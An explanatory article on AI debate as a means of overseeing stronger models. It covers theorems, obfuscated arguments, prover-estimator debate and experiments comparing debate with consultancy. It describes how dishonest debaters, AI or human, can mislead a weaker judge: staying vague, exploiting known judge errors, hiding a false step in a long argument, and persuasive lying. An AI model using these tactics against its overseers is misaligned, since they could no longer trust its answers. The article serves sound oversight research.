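In a few other debates, experts on theoretical computer science argued before a lay judge. In the first, the judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. Debaters can have a good refutation and not use it because they don't realise the judge needs it. In the second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout.

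Refuting a lie is also easy only if one refutation is enough. In the proposed game, a debater wins by exposing a flaw in any one of its opponent's arguments. Judges may find that rule unnatural, because if the liar makes one moving argument and one weak one, and the honest debater refutes the weak one, the judge may still believe the moving one. The rule is harder to defend when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, since one bad piece may not matter. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated its confidence in it.

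### A judge who makes mistakes

The theorem assumes a judge who has limited time but never makes an error. Human judges do make errors, and a dishonest debater can choose which ones to exploit. Imagine a judge who correctly classifies every number up to 64 except 57, which she thinks is prime. She is right about more than 98% of the numbers, but the proposer in the earlier example would still win every time if it knew about her mistake, because it chose where to put its false count. Having several judges vote could correct random slips, but not a mistake that most of them share.

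Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who gives up a bias once someone points it out may reach conclusions far beyond her own ability, while one who welcomes arguments that flatter the bias may end up worse than before. Debate might therefore work only when the judge's ability is above some threshold. They call this only an intuition, and they don't know which side of the threshold people are on.

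Later theorists represent the judge differently. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) models a task as a set of instructions that sometimes call for a human judgment, and treats the person as an *oracle*, a black box that answers particular questions. The aim is to consult her as rarely as possible. Her judgment no longer has to be a simple program, but it can still be wrong. Such a model defines the "correct" answer as whatever the instructions and her judgments together imply, so if she is wrong about something that matters, even a perfect debate will reproduce her mistake.

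One precaution is to reject arguments that a single misjudgment could overturn. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If the proposer says that 50 do, one misjudged paper reverses the result. With 66, at least 17 would have to be wrong. In their protocol, the critic can win by showing that the proposer's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

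The rules can also let a debater win by showing that the question is too hard to settle. In a debate about a Go position with a limit of 100 moves, a debater might claim that the game will last longer than that. The two then play on, one trying to win quickly and the other to hold out. If the game is still going after 100 moves, the claim of ignorance was justified. Irving and colleagues thought that honest ignorance would be a harmless way for debate to fail, but that if the judge rewarded it too easily, the best strategy would be to argue that nobody can know anything.

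## What if a false argument is too long or too hard to check?

The critic in the prime-counting example could always tell which half of the range contained the false total. When people debated physics problems in ordinary English, the honest side often had no similar way to find the error.

### Cross-examination, and the lies it doesn't catch

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes a project at OpenAI in late 2019 that looked for ways a non-expert could get correct answers from experts. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports the later results. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the harder problems alone.

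Dishonest debaters did well at first by being evasive, so the researchers made the rules stricter. Each debater had to set out definite claims, one disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. But a debater could still be vague early on and choose a meaning later. In the dispute over the garden wall, the builder might say that the footing was "deep enough". He could later say he meant deep enough to be legal if the debate turned to building regulations, or deep enough for clay if it turned to the soil.

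Barnes and Christiano used *cross-examination* to stop this. The organisers save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can question that copy later, and the copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. A liar must therefore decide in advance exactly what it means, or its copies will contradict it in front of the judge. People can't be copied, so for human debates they suggested questioning a teammate who had read only as far as the disputed statement.

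Cross-examination forces a liar to commit to the details, which helps only if the honest debater can then point to the false one. Barnes and Christiano found that the honest debater often can't. A debater can safely commit to every detail of an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a false step that neither debater can feasibly locate.

Such arguments are surprisingly easy to build. Suppose the footing is to blame and the builder wants to deny it. He picks a fact that nobody knows and makes two statements:

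- The clay shrank by more than two centimetres last summer.
- If the clay shrank by more than two centimetres, the footing isn't to blame.

The two statements together imply his answer, which is false, so one of them must be false too. The second is false if the clay did shrink that much, and otherwise the first is. His rival may have seen enough walls to be sure about the footing and still not know which statement to attack.

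The builder can then defend each statement with two more. Barnes and Christiano show in formal logic that this produces four statements, exactly one of them false, and that all four are equally likely to be the false one if the unknown facts are like coin tosses. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, and still only one is false.

### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an argument has a thousand steps and one of them is false. The critic knows that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false, and it must name that step to win. If it guesses, it wins one debate in a thousand. In self-play, the dishonest debater would be rewarded in the other 999, so training would teach the model to argue this way. Repeatedly halving the disputed part of the argument doesn't help, because the critic would have to guess which half contains the error.

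The judge could relax the rule and let the critic win by insisting that there is an error somewhere. But a dishonest critic could then make the same complaint about a thousand-step argument with no errors, and the judge would struggle to tell the two cases apart. If she starts out 50% confident in the argument, checking one random step and finding it correct raises her confidence to only 50.025%. After 500 correct steps she should be 67% sure. To be 95% sure she needs almost 950, and a judge who can check that many steps has little need for a debate.

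Random checks work on an argument that can tolerate a few mistakes. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and its conclusion fails only if at least 100 of them are false. If the conclusion does fail, checking 30 random steps will expose a false one about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search, it can tolerate errors, or there is some special reason to think that the debaters would find a flaw.

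An expert can know that an answer is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake in an argument for it. The 617-digit number RSA-2048 is an example. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them is far beyond any known method. A liar can claim that the number has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to make progress on factoring the number to say which.

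Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a careful judge, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They were more worried about physics, where the dishonest arguments had no such distinguishing feature. An expert may reject an answer because of experience with hundreds of similar problems, but that experience may not help with an argument made up of small steps for a layperson. The expert may also find the argument's route suspicious but be unable to tell the judge why.

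As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The evidence for this is rather informal and consists mainly of worked examples. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The tactic was less obviously useful in free-form debates, where liars had easier ways to cause confusion.

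The result also changed what researchers could expect from cross-examination in theory. If debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the questions debate can settle from the class PSPACE to the class NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. But Barnes and Christiano argued that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the honest debater has the resources to verify.

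### Making the debater write everything out

One solution is to ban arguments that the honest debater can't check. *Doubly-efficient debate*, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, limits the work that the honest debater and the judge must do, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. If solving the problem alone takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs at most a fixed multiple of *T* log *T* steps. When *T* is a million, *T* log *T* is about 20 million. The number of questions the judge asks people doesn't grow with *T*.

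The mathematics here also treats human judgment as an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in the 2024 version that the oracle's role depends on who consults it. When a debater consults it, the model predicts what a person would say, using what it learned in training. The model can use that prediction in any way and doesn't have to report it truthfully. When the judge consults the oracle, somebody asks a real person. Only the judge's questions count towards the number of human judgments used.

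In the simplest version, the proposer writes out the whole argument and the judge checks only the step that the critic disputes, as in the million-step calculation described earlier. If a person can judge each step of the thousand-step argument, the critic can predict those judgments, work through all thousand and name the false one. The liar can't use the RSA trick, because "no prime factor below *X*" isn't a step that a person can judge, and writing it out as separate divisions could take about 10³⁰⁸ lines.

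Shamir proved that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of the result of an enormous calculation. But his method needs an exact mathematical definition of the task, and it fails when some steps require asking a person. Debate avoids this problem because it has a second debater who wants to expose errors.

People also disagree, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who asks an AI system to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. The system excludes one study and predicts that 75% of people would agree it has a clear flaw. If the critic objects, the judge asks a sample of people. The proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

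Some steps in this version depend on chance, and a liar would like to choose the result. Cross-examination prevents this by letting each debater ask a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The result is random if either number is, so the liar can't control it.

The probabilistic theorem covers tasks whose results aren't too sensitive to small changes in human judgment. If every probability in the oracle changes by at most some small amount, the probability of a final "yes" must change by at most *K* times that amount. For these tasks, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and taking the majority result of repeated debates raises this figure. The number of human judgments needed depends on *K*², however long the task is.

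A fixed number of human judgments can still be large. With the constants printed in the 2023 protocol and *K* equal to 1, the judge would need roughly 20 million of them on a single disputed step, because the protocol requires her to estimate a probability very precisely. People who write proofs like this rarely look for the smallest workable number, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked version with different constants. Even so, the theorem doesn't show that a few raters would be enough.

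The more serious restriction is that the theorems cover only arguments that a debater can write out in full and that a person could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end. For a large piece of software, the proposer would have to explain how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a short computation that an AI system can follow may become far too long when written in a form that people can judge. If the debaters leave parts of the argument unwritten and expand only what is in dispute, obfuscated arguments become possible again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed them as future work in their slides on the protocol.

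### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to short debates about huge arguments but no longer requires the critic to find the error. The proposer becomes a *prover*, which splits claims into smaller ones. The critic becomes an *estimator*, which only has to say how likely each claim is. The debate works as follows:

1. The prover answers "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is "yes". The prover gets a small reward, which is higher on average if the estimator considers its answer likely.
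2. The prover splits the claim in dispute into a few subclaims. It also states whether the estimator's probability for that claim was too low, too high or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they are connected. It might say that exactly one of them is false, for example.
4. The protocol compares the old probability for the claim with what the new probabilities imply about it. If they differ in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains and the estimator loses the same amount. If they differ in the other direction, the prover loses.
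5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. Once a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it. The protocol then compares the estimator's last probability with that person's verdict.

In step 4, the actual protocol draws a random set of true and false answers from the estimator's probabilities, which gives the same result on average. The stakes grow each round, so the comparison with human judgment counts most.

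Now return to the thousand-step argument with one false step. The estimator knows that the conclusion is false and doesn't know where the error is. The prover splits the argument into ten blocks of 100 steps, then splits one of those into ten blocks of ten, and finally splits one of those into single steps. The estimator can spread its doubt evenly:

| Claim in dispute | Estimator's probability that it is true |
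|---|---|
| All 1,000 steps are correct | 0% |
| The chosen block of 100 is correct | 90% |
| The chosen block of 10 is correct | 99% |
| The chosen step is correct | 99.9% |

These figures are consistent with each other, so the prover gains nothing on average from the comparisons along the way. At the end, a person checks the chosen step. If the prover has said that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 when the step is correct, which happens 999 times in 1,000. It loses 0.999 the one time the step is wrong, so its average gain is zero.

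The prover could gain only if it knew something about where the error is. When neither side can find the flaw, a critic in an ordinary debate loses, but an estimator breaks even and the prover loses its opening reward. The proof extends this idea to other obfuscated arguments. The estimator needs probabilities that the prover can't reliably tell apart from the truth, even if some are wrong.

### Small doubts about a sound argument

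The estimator can use the same freedom to doubt to defeat an honest prover. Suppose all thousand steps are correct and the estimator dishonestly gives the probabilities in the table. The honest prover calls them too low every time. It gains nothing on average until a person confirms the last step, and then it gains only 0.001. The estimator has said that a true claim is certainly false, but its largest visible mistake is a tenth of a percentage point.

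Whether the estimator gains from this lie depends on how quickly the stakes grow. The protocol multiplies them by a number *ρ* (rho) at each stage. With three splits, the opening reward for a right answer is 1/*ρ*⁴, which an honest estimator has to concede. If *ρ* is 10, that reward is 0.0001. The estimator would lose 0.001 by lying, so it does better to be honest. If *ρ* is 4, the opening reward is about 0.0039, so the estimator does better to lie and lose only 0.001, and the honest prover gets less than it should.

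A sound argument is therefore safe only if it is *stable* enough for the chosen *ρ*. Suppose each subclaim in a split has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, however the errors are connected. The split is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong. Every split that might come up in the debate must be *ρ*-stable.

The researchers give the example of a claim that most published studies support a drug. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that it works. A hundred of those 400 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. To make the claim look certainly false, an estimator would have to give each supporting study, on average, a 25% chance of being wrong. Since 4 × 25% is 100%, this argument is stable with *ρ* = 4. A chain of 400 steps that all have to be true needs *ρ* = 400, because an estimator can reject it by giving each step only a 0.25%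 chance of being wrong.

Any split into ten parts is stable with *ρ* = 10, because the conclusion can't be wrong unless at least one part is. Setting *ρ* that high protects the honest prover but slows training, because the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows roughly as *ρ* raised to the number of splits. With three splits, that is 64 debates for *ρ* = 4 and 1,000 for *ρ* = 10, which is no better than picking subclaims at random.

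The main theorem has two parts, which computer scientists call completeness and soundness. Let *d* be the number of successive splits.

- **Completeness:** if the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up, and its argument is *ρ*-stable, then by being honest it earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is.
- **Soundness:** for any prover, some estimator with a limited amount of extra computing power can hold the prover's average earnings to its share of right answers times 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), plus a small margin.

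With *ρ* = 4 and three splits, an honest prover can earn 0.0039 per debate. A prover that answers correctly 60% of the time can earn at most about 0.0023 plus the margin, so it has a reason to improve. Soundness doesn't require a stable argument. Without one, the protocol may reject a true answer, but it won't systematically reward false ones as long as the estimator plays well.

This version of the theorem is from July 2026. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error, which came from defining stability with conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong.

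The theorem does not yet provide a usable method. It concerns average payoffs, so it doesn't guarantee that a judge will reach the right verdict in any particular debate. It also shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof builds one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the truth, which nobody would have in practice, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

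The extra computing power may also be large. The bound is multiplied by 8 for each subclaim in a split, which comes to 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. It also grows as the margin shrinks. A margin of one-tenth of the honest prover's reward in the last example multiplies it by about 6.5 million. These are upper limits, and a trained model might need far less computing power. But they rule out splitting the drug question directly into 600 studies. A debate would have to group the studies first, and each stage of the grouping would also have to be stable.

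### Questions that may have no stable argument

Mathematical proofs are the obvious problem, since one false step can ruin a proof. The researchers suggest that debaters could give formal proofs of mathematical subclaims for a computer to check, and use prover-estimator debate for less exact matters. They hope that important questions divide neatly into those that need exact reasoning and those that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence, as many questions in empirical science and law do.

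The physics debates give some reason to doubt this. Barnes and Christiano also drew up *honest* arguments for two of their problems. Less than half of each argument, written out, already contained about 20 or 30 claims. In one of them, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim for the honest side to win, which they thought was probably unreasonable to ask. The arguments explained in words how objects move, but they depended on exact reasoning almost as much as a proof does.

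An argument that a computer program works could be stable or unstable. If the argument for a 5,000-line program is that every line is correct, one bad line defeats it. The prover might do better with a large set of overlapping tests, which could support the conclusion that the program probably works even if the estimator distrusts any one test. The prover needs only one stable argument, no matter how many unstable ones exist. But tests can miss a rare failure, and if the question is whether the program *ever* fails, there may be no stable argument.

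Some knowledge may not fit into any argument of this kind. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may recognise a disease without being able to list steps that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano thought debate was suited to step-by-step reasoning and that supervisors would need another reason to trust what a model had learned from patterns in data.

### An attempt to train the two roles

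In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train real language models as a prover and an estimator. Both started as copies of a Llama model with about one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The two models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger commercial models replaced the human judge. Training lasted up to 100 rounds. The estimator learned after each round from the squared difference between its probabilities and the larger models' verdicts, and the prover learned from its rewards every fifth round.

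Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover hardly changed from the original model, so an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also failed to improve steadily, even though the eight-billion version trained for four days, completing 120 rounds.

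One sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou's experiment is too small to support their claim that the failure was structural and not merely a matter of scale. The theorem assumes a prover that can split a claim sensibly and answer the parts, but these models often couldn't split claims sensibly. Guan and Hou tested three model sizes, all small and briefly trained, so their results can't show what a capable model would learn. Their abstract also describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed.

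The experiment also didn't test the problem that the protocol is meant to solve. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws and didn't measure obfuscation. They acknowledge these limitations and say that their results don't refute the protocol. The results do show that the right incentives aren't enough to get learning started when the subclaims are incoherent and the verdicts on them are noisy. Guan and Hou recommend making the verdicts reliable first, then training the estimator separately until its probabilities are accurate, and testing hidden flaws only after joint training is stable.

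## Does debate help a judge who knows less than the debaters?

The theorems in the last two sections concern debaters who argue almost perfectly. Experimenters have tested whether judges become more accurate after an ordinary debate between people or existing AI models. Debate has helped most clearly when the debaters had read something the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything, debate helped some judges, made no difference to others and made a few less accurate.

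### Stories that the judge hasn't read

The early experiments all took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the first two in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. In one, each side made a single argument, and in the other the debate had two turns. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

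Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with more experienced debaters and no fixed number of rounds. They used questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but that every reader with unlimited time got right. The judge chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. In 91% of debates, she initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right, so she would have done little better than guessing without the debate.

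The researchers also replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and kept human judges:

| Who argued | Judge's accuracy after debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Having an opponent argue the other side helped the judge when the debaters were people but not when they were GPT-4, probably because GPT-4 was bad at lying. When arguing unopposed for the wrong answer, people fooled the judge 40% of the time and GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer than when it defended the wrong one. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. About 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for people.

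The human result is encouraging but not very secure. It comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two procedures were equally good. The consultancies also started about four months after the debates, and some of the participants had changed by then.

The judges were also overconfident. Under this experiment's scoring rule, a judge who said "50–50" at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies, so by this measure they would have done better to stop at 50–50 than to hear a consultant. Deductions for extra rounds explain only about 0.2 of the 1.24 points lost in consultancies. Most of the loss came from confident mistakes, which a logarithmic rule penalizes heavily. A judge who is right 74% of the time but always claims to be 95% sure would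 average −1.18.

Michael and colleagues also read the cases that judges got wrong. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent can quote that evidence, but in 46% of the mistaken debates the honest debater had left out something important. In 25% of the mistaken debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

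Later results make it less likely that this last figure explains why the short debates of 2022 failed. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiments, human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds, and extra rounds did not help the AI judges. The debaters' skill may have mattered more, though the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

### Why AI debaters did better in 2024

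Khan and colleagues used the same kind of story with AI debaters. As described earlier, both human and AI judges did clearly better after debate than after consultancy. The main debater was GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version of the model that had failed to benefit from an opponent in 2023. They also made it more persuasive by having it write 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge.

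This extra effort improves lying consultants as well as debaters. As consultants became more persuasive, judges became less accurate, so part of the gap between debate and consultancy comes from consultancy getting worse. But debate also did much better than direct answering. Debate and consultancy both gave the judge at most 900 words to read, so debate didn't beat consultancy by supplying more text.

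The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best, so the human judges were not typical members of the public. After debates, they tended to be underconfident in their verdicts, whereas the judges of 2023 were overconfident. Counting only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. In practice, a supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and look more closely at the rest.

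Both experiments relied on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues say that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right.

Most of the benefit may even have come from the quotations. Kenton and colleagues point out that Khan's judges did better with the quotations alone than with the quotations and the arguments together. In the garden-wall dispute, the householder would similarly learn more from the two contractors' photographs than from anything they say about them. Opposition still helps, because a lone contractor with something to hide would choose which photographs she sees, while two opposed contractors would show her both sets. But a judge who had already seen all the photographs might gain little from opposition.

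### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, only the debaters could see a source text. Five others had no hidden text and covered school mathematics, logic, general knowledge, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth paired questions with images that everyone could see. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds. Four AI models acted as judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

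On the questions with a hidden text, debate beat both consultancy and direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than when it answered directly. So the earlier finding did not depend on science-fiction stories or on one company's models. On the five sets of text questions with nothing hidden, the comparison with direct answering was much less favourable:

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with direct answering |
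|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Lower |

Here *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. One *p* of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence that debate helps. On the questions with images, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly either.

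The middle two judges are the relevant ones for scalable oversight. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and could work out the answer itself, so it had little to learn from them. Half of what it read also argued for the wrong answer.

The mistakes show why a capability gap is harder to bridge. The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their best judge had chosen wrongly, and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. Often the honest debater had already pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge hadn't used the point. Someone who hasn't read a story can usually understand a decisive quotation from it, but a judge who can't follow a logical step also can't assess a debater's correct claim that the step is invalid.

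They also read 12 mistaken verdicts about common misconceptions, and the mistakes had more varied causes. In six cases the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater interpreted it in a way that made the wrong answer look right. In two others the honest debater argued badly. Two other judges didn't pay attention to the whole question. Clearer questions might have prevented half of these mistakes.

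Kenton and colleagues suggest that debate might do better if developers trained models to judge it. Existing training mostly teaches models to answer questions, which gives direct answering an advantage. That may be right, but few simple adjustments helped. Judges did no better after three rounds of debate than after one, and seeing six worked examples first didn't help them. Asking the judge to reason in writing before deciding either made no difference or reduced its accuracy.

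### A critic who checks better than the judge

In a study published in May 2026, Elasky and colleagues used much stronger models to look for the conditions under which debate does help a judge who can see everything. A proposer wrote its own solution to a problem, and a critic, the same model in a different role, decided whether to agree with it. Both then defended their positions for two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison procedure, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution alone.

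The problems were 976 programming-contest questions and 120 visual logic puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver works out a rule from examples and then produces exactly the right grid of coloured squares. The researchers could check solutions to both kinds of problem automatically, but the judge couldn't.

Judges were scored by *macro-F1*, the average of one score for identifying right solutions and another for identifying wrong ones. Each score falls when the judge misses solutions of that kind or mislabels others as that kind. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 60% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 37.5 out of 100 because it scores zero on identifying wrong solutions.

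Debate beat consultancy for the pairs of models in the first three rows below. In the last two rows, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

| Problems | Debater / judge | Solved alone, debater / judge | Debate minus consultancy | One critique minus solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
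| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The first three gains were 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points in ordinary accuracy. The last column compares a judge that saw the solution and the critic's first assessment, but none of the later speeches, with one that saw only the solution. For the three successful pairs, the full debate did not do measurably better than that first assessment, and the judge gave the same verdict with either in 94% to 99% of cases. Reading one critique also takes much less work than reading a debate.

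Elasky and colleagues found that the successful pairs had two things in common. First, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when shown only the solution. In the two unsuccessful pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic. Second, the judge checked what the critic said.

Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list. It stores zero, then goes through the list and replaces the stored number whenever it finds a larger one. A good critic points out that the program will wrongly return zero for the list −3, −5. The judge might not have thought to try negative numbers, but it can trace the program's two steps and see that the critic is right. A weak judge may instead write that the proposer believes the program works and the critic believes it doesn't, then side with whichever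 sounds more convincing.

The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had done its own working. In the three successful pairs, it had done so at least 88% of the time after both consultancy and debate. Adding a second debater seems to have made two other judges less likely to do their own working. The smaller gpt-oss model did so in 82% of the samples after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the figure for the smallest Qwen model dropped from 67% to 53%.

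A follow-up test supports the first condition. The researchers kept the programming debates from the top row and replaced the judge with a copy of the stronger debater. The new judge scored 80.5 after consultancy and 83.7 after debate, while the old judge scored 69.2 and 83.3. The advantage of debate therefore shrank from 14 points to about 3, because the better judge could find most of the errors without help.

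Another test showed that part of debate's original 14-point advantage came from the judge's instructions. The judge had been told to distrust the proposer's defence of its own work, and after consultancy it rejected too many correct solutions. With simpler instructions, the consultancy score rose and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points. The researchers treat this lower figure as the more reliable estimate for that pair.

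Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The two conditions also either both held or both failed in every pair, so the experiment can't show whether a judge needs both. In June 2026 the researchers added three more pairings, on mathematics problems, to their online summary, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. They now describe the condition differently, saying that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of capability, which depends on the subject.

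These descriptions make different predictions about what happens when the judge improves. Debate should become more useful if the judge has to be above a threshold of ability, but less useful if it depends on the critic's advantage over the judge. In the follow-up test, it became less useful. Both descriptions could be true at different levels of ability, in which case debate would help most when the judge is strong enough to use a critique but still needs one. The 2024 results fit this pattern, since GPT-3.5 benefited slightly while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate.

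The new mathematics results also show that whether debate appears to help depends on what it is compared with. For the gpt-oss pair, the judge scored 74.6 with debate, 68.2 with consultancy, and 75.0 when it saw the solution without any argument. Debate avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence, but it did not improve on showing the judge the solution alone.

### What should debate have to beat?

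Researchers disagree about what to compare debate with, partly because they want to know different things. Most early experiments used a coin toss to assign the consultant an answer to defend. Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that debate should have to beat a consultant that chooses its own side. Developers would train this consultant to be as convincing as possible and then accept whichever answer it chose to defend.

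Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which side to argue, can work even if the consultant might be dishonest. Suppose that judges, on average, find a good case for the truth slightly more convincing than a good case for a falsehood. They might rate the true case 6 out of 10 and the false one 5, with so much random variation that any single rating is almost meaningless. In a debate, the judge compares two of these unreliable ratings, so she picks the right side only slightly more than half of the time. A consultant that has learned from thousands of ratings will know that the truth scores better on average, and will argue for it every time. Roger used simplified models of this kind to show that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate.

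He also pointed out that a consultant that is free to choose which answer to defend can work through a long calculation first and then defend the result. A debater that must defend a particular answer has less reason to calculate honestly, since the result may help the other side.

In a reply to Roger, a researcher who had worked on the earlier experiments defended the coin toss, arguing that a judge can score well with a reliable consultant just by agreeing with it, whereas starting from 50–50 makes it much easier to see how much she learns from each procedure. The researcher added that debaters could choose their answers too, so open consultancy should be compared with an equally open debate. Roger agreed that debate gets the same benefit if the verdicts help to train whichever model picks the answer. He accepted ordinary consultancy as a comparison for studying how debate works, but still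 wanted a stronger one for deciding which method to use.

Khan, who had led the hidden-story experiments, rejected the assumption that an unopposed argument is more convincing when it is true. He said he could make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is a fraction and another that it isn't, and a judge who heard only one might accept it. In a debate, she could compare the two. If unopposed falsehoods are sometimes more convincing than unopposed truths, an open consultant can always choose to mislead the judge, while one assigned its side by coin toss must defend the truth half the time.

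This question is about what training would do, but the 2024 experiments didn't train the consultants. Kenton and colleagues did compare open consultancy with *open debate*, in which one debater defends the answer the model would give on its own and the other must oppose it. After Roger commented on the results, Kenton and colleagues looked for bugs and published a correction that raised the accuracy of open consultancy. In the corrected results, when there was a hidden text, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other questions, the best judge was about equally accurate with both, and weaker judges again did better with consultancy.

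When the model had chosen the right answer, judges were slightly less likely to accept it after a debate than after consultancy, but when it had chosen the wrong one, they were much more likely to reject it. Suppose a model is right about 84 questions and wrong about 16. After consultancy, a judge might accept 95% of the right answers and reject 20% of the wrong ones, giving 83 correct verdicts. After debate, she might accept 85% and reject 60%, giving 81. She would be slightly less accurate overall after debate but would catch three times as many of the model's mistakes. Consultancy would be the better choice here for someone who wants answers from a reliable model, but debate would probably be better for someone who is training a model and wants to avoid rewarding its mistakes.

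Elasky and colleagues found a similar result. For their three successful pairs, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of right solutions it rejected. They avoided the trade-off between these errors by allowing the critic to agree, so it didn't have to invent faults in good work.

Some debate researchers object that this critic is no longer an adversary and is closer to an extra marker whose opinion the judge can read. Elasky's team accepted that their format wasn't adversarial, and the data partly support the comparison with a marker. In the successful pairs, the judge's score was always within 3 points of the critic's, and when the critic was wrong, the judge usually did much worse. The judge seems to have relied heavily on the critic even when it did some working itself.

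The arguments for debate in economics and computer science depend on an opponent who gains by exposing a false claim. The critic here was not rewarded for finding errors. When it misjudged a solution, it usually approved a wrong one, which is to be expected from a model marking its own work. A critic who had to oppose every solution would have more reason to keep looking for errors, but it would also attack correct solutions, and the judge would need to be able to tell which attacks had failed.

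## What happens when one debater is stronger than the other?

Most of the AI debates described so far matched a model against a copy of itself. When two different models debate, the better debater has an advantage whether or not it is right. The harm this does depends on how large that advantage is relative to the advantage of arguing for the truth. Tournaments between models allow a rough comparison.

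### Rating debaters like chess players

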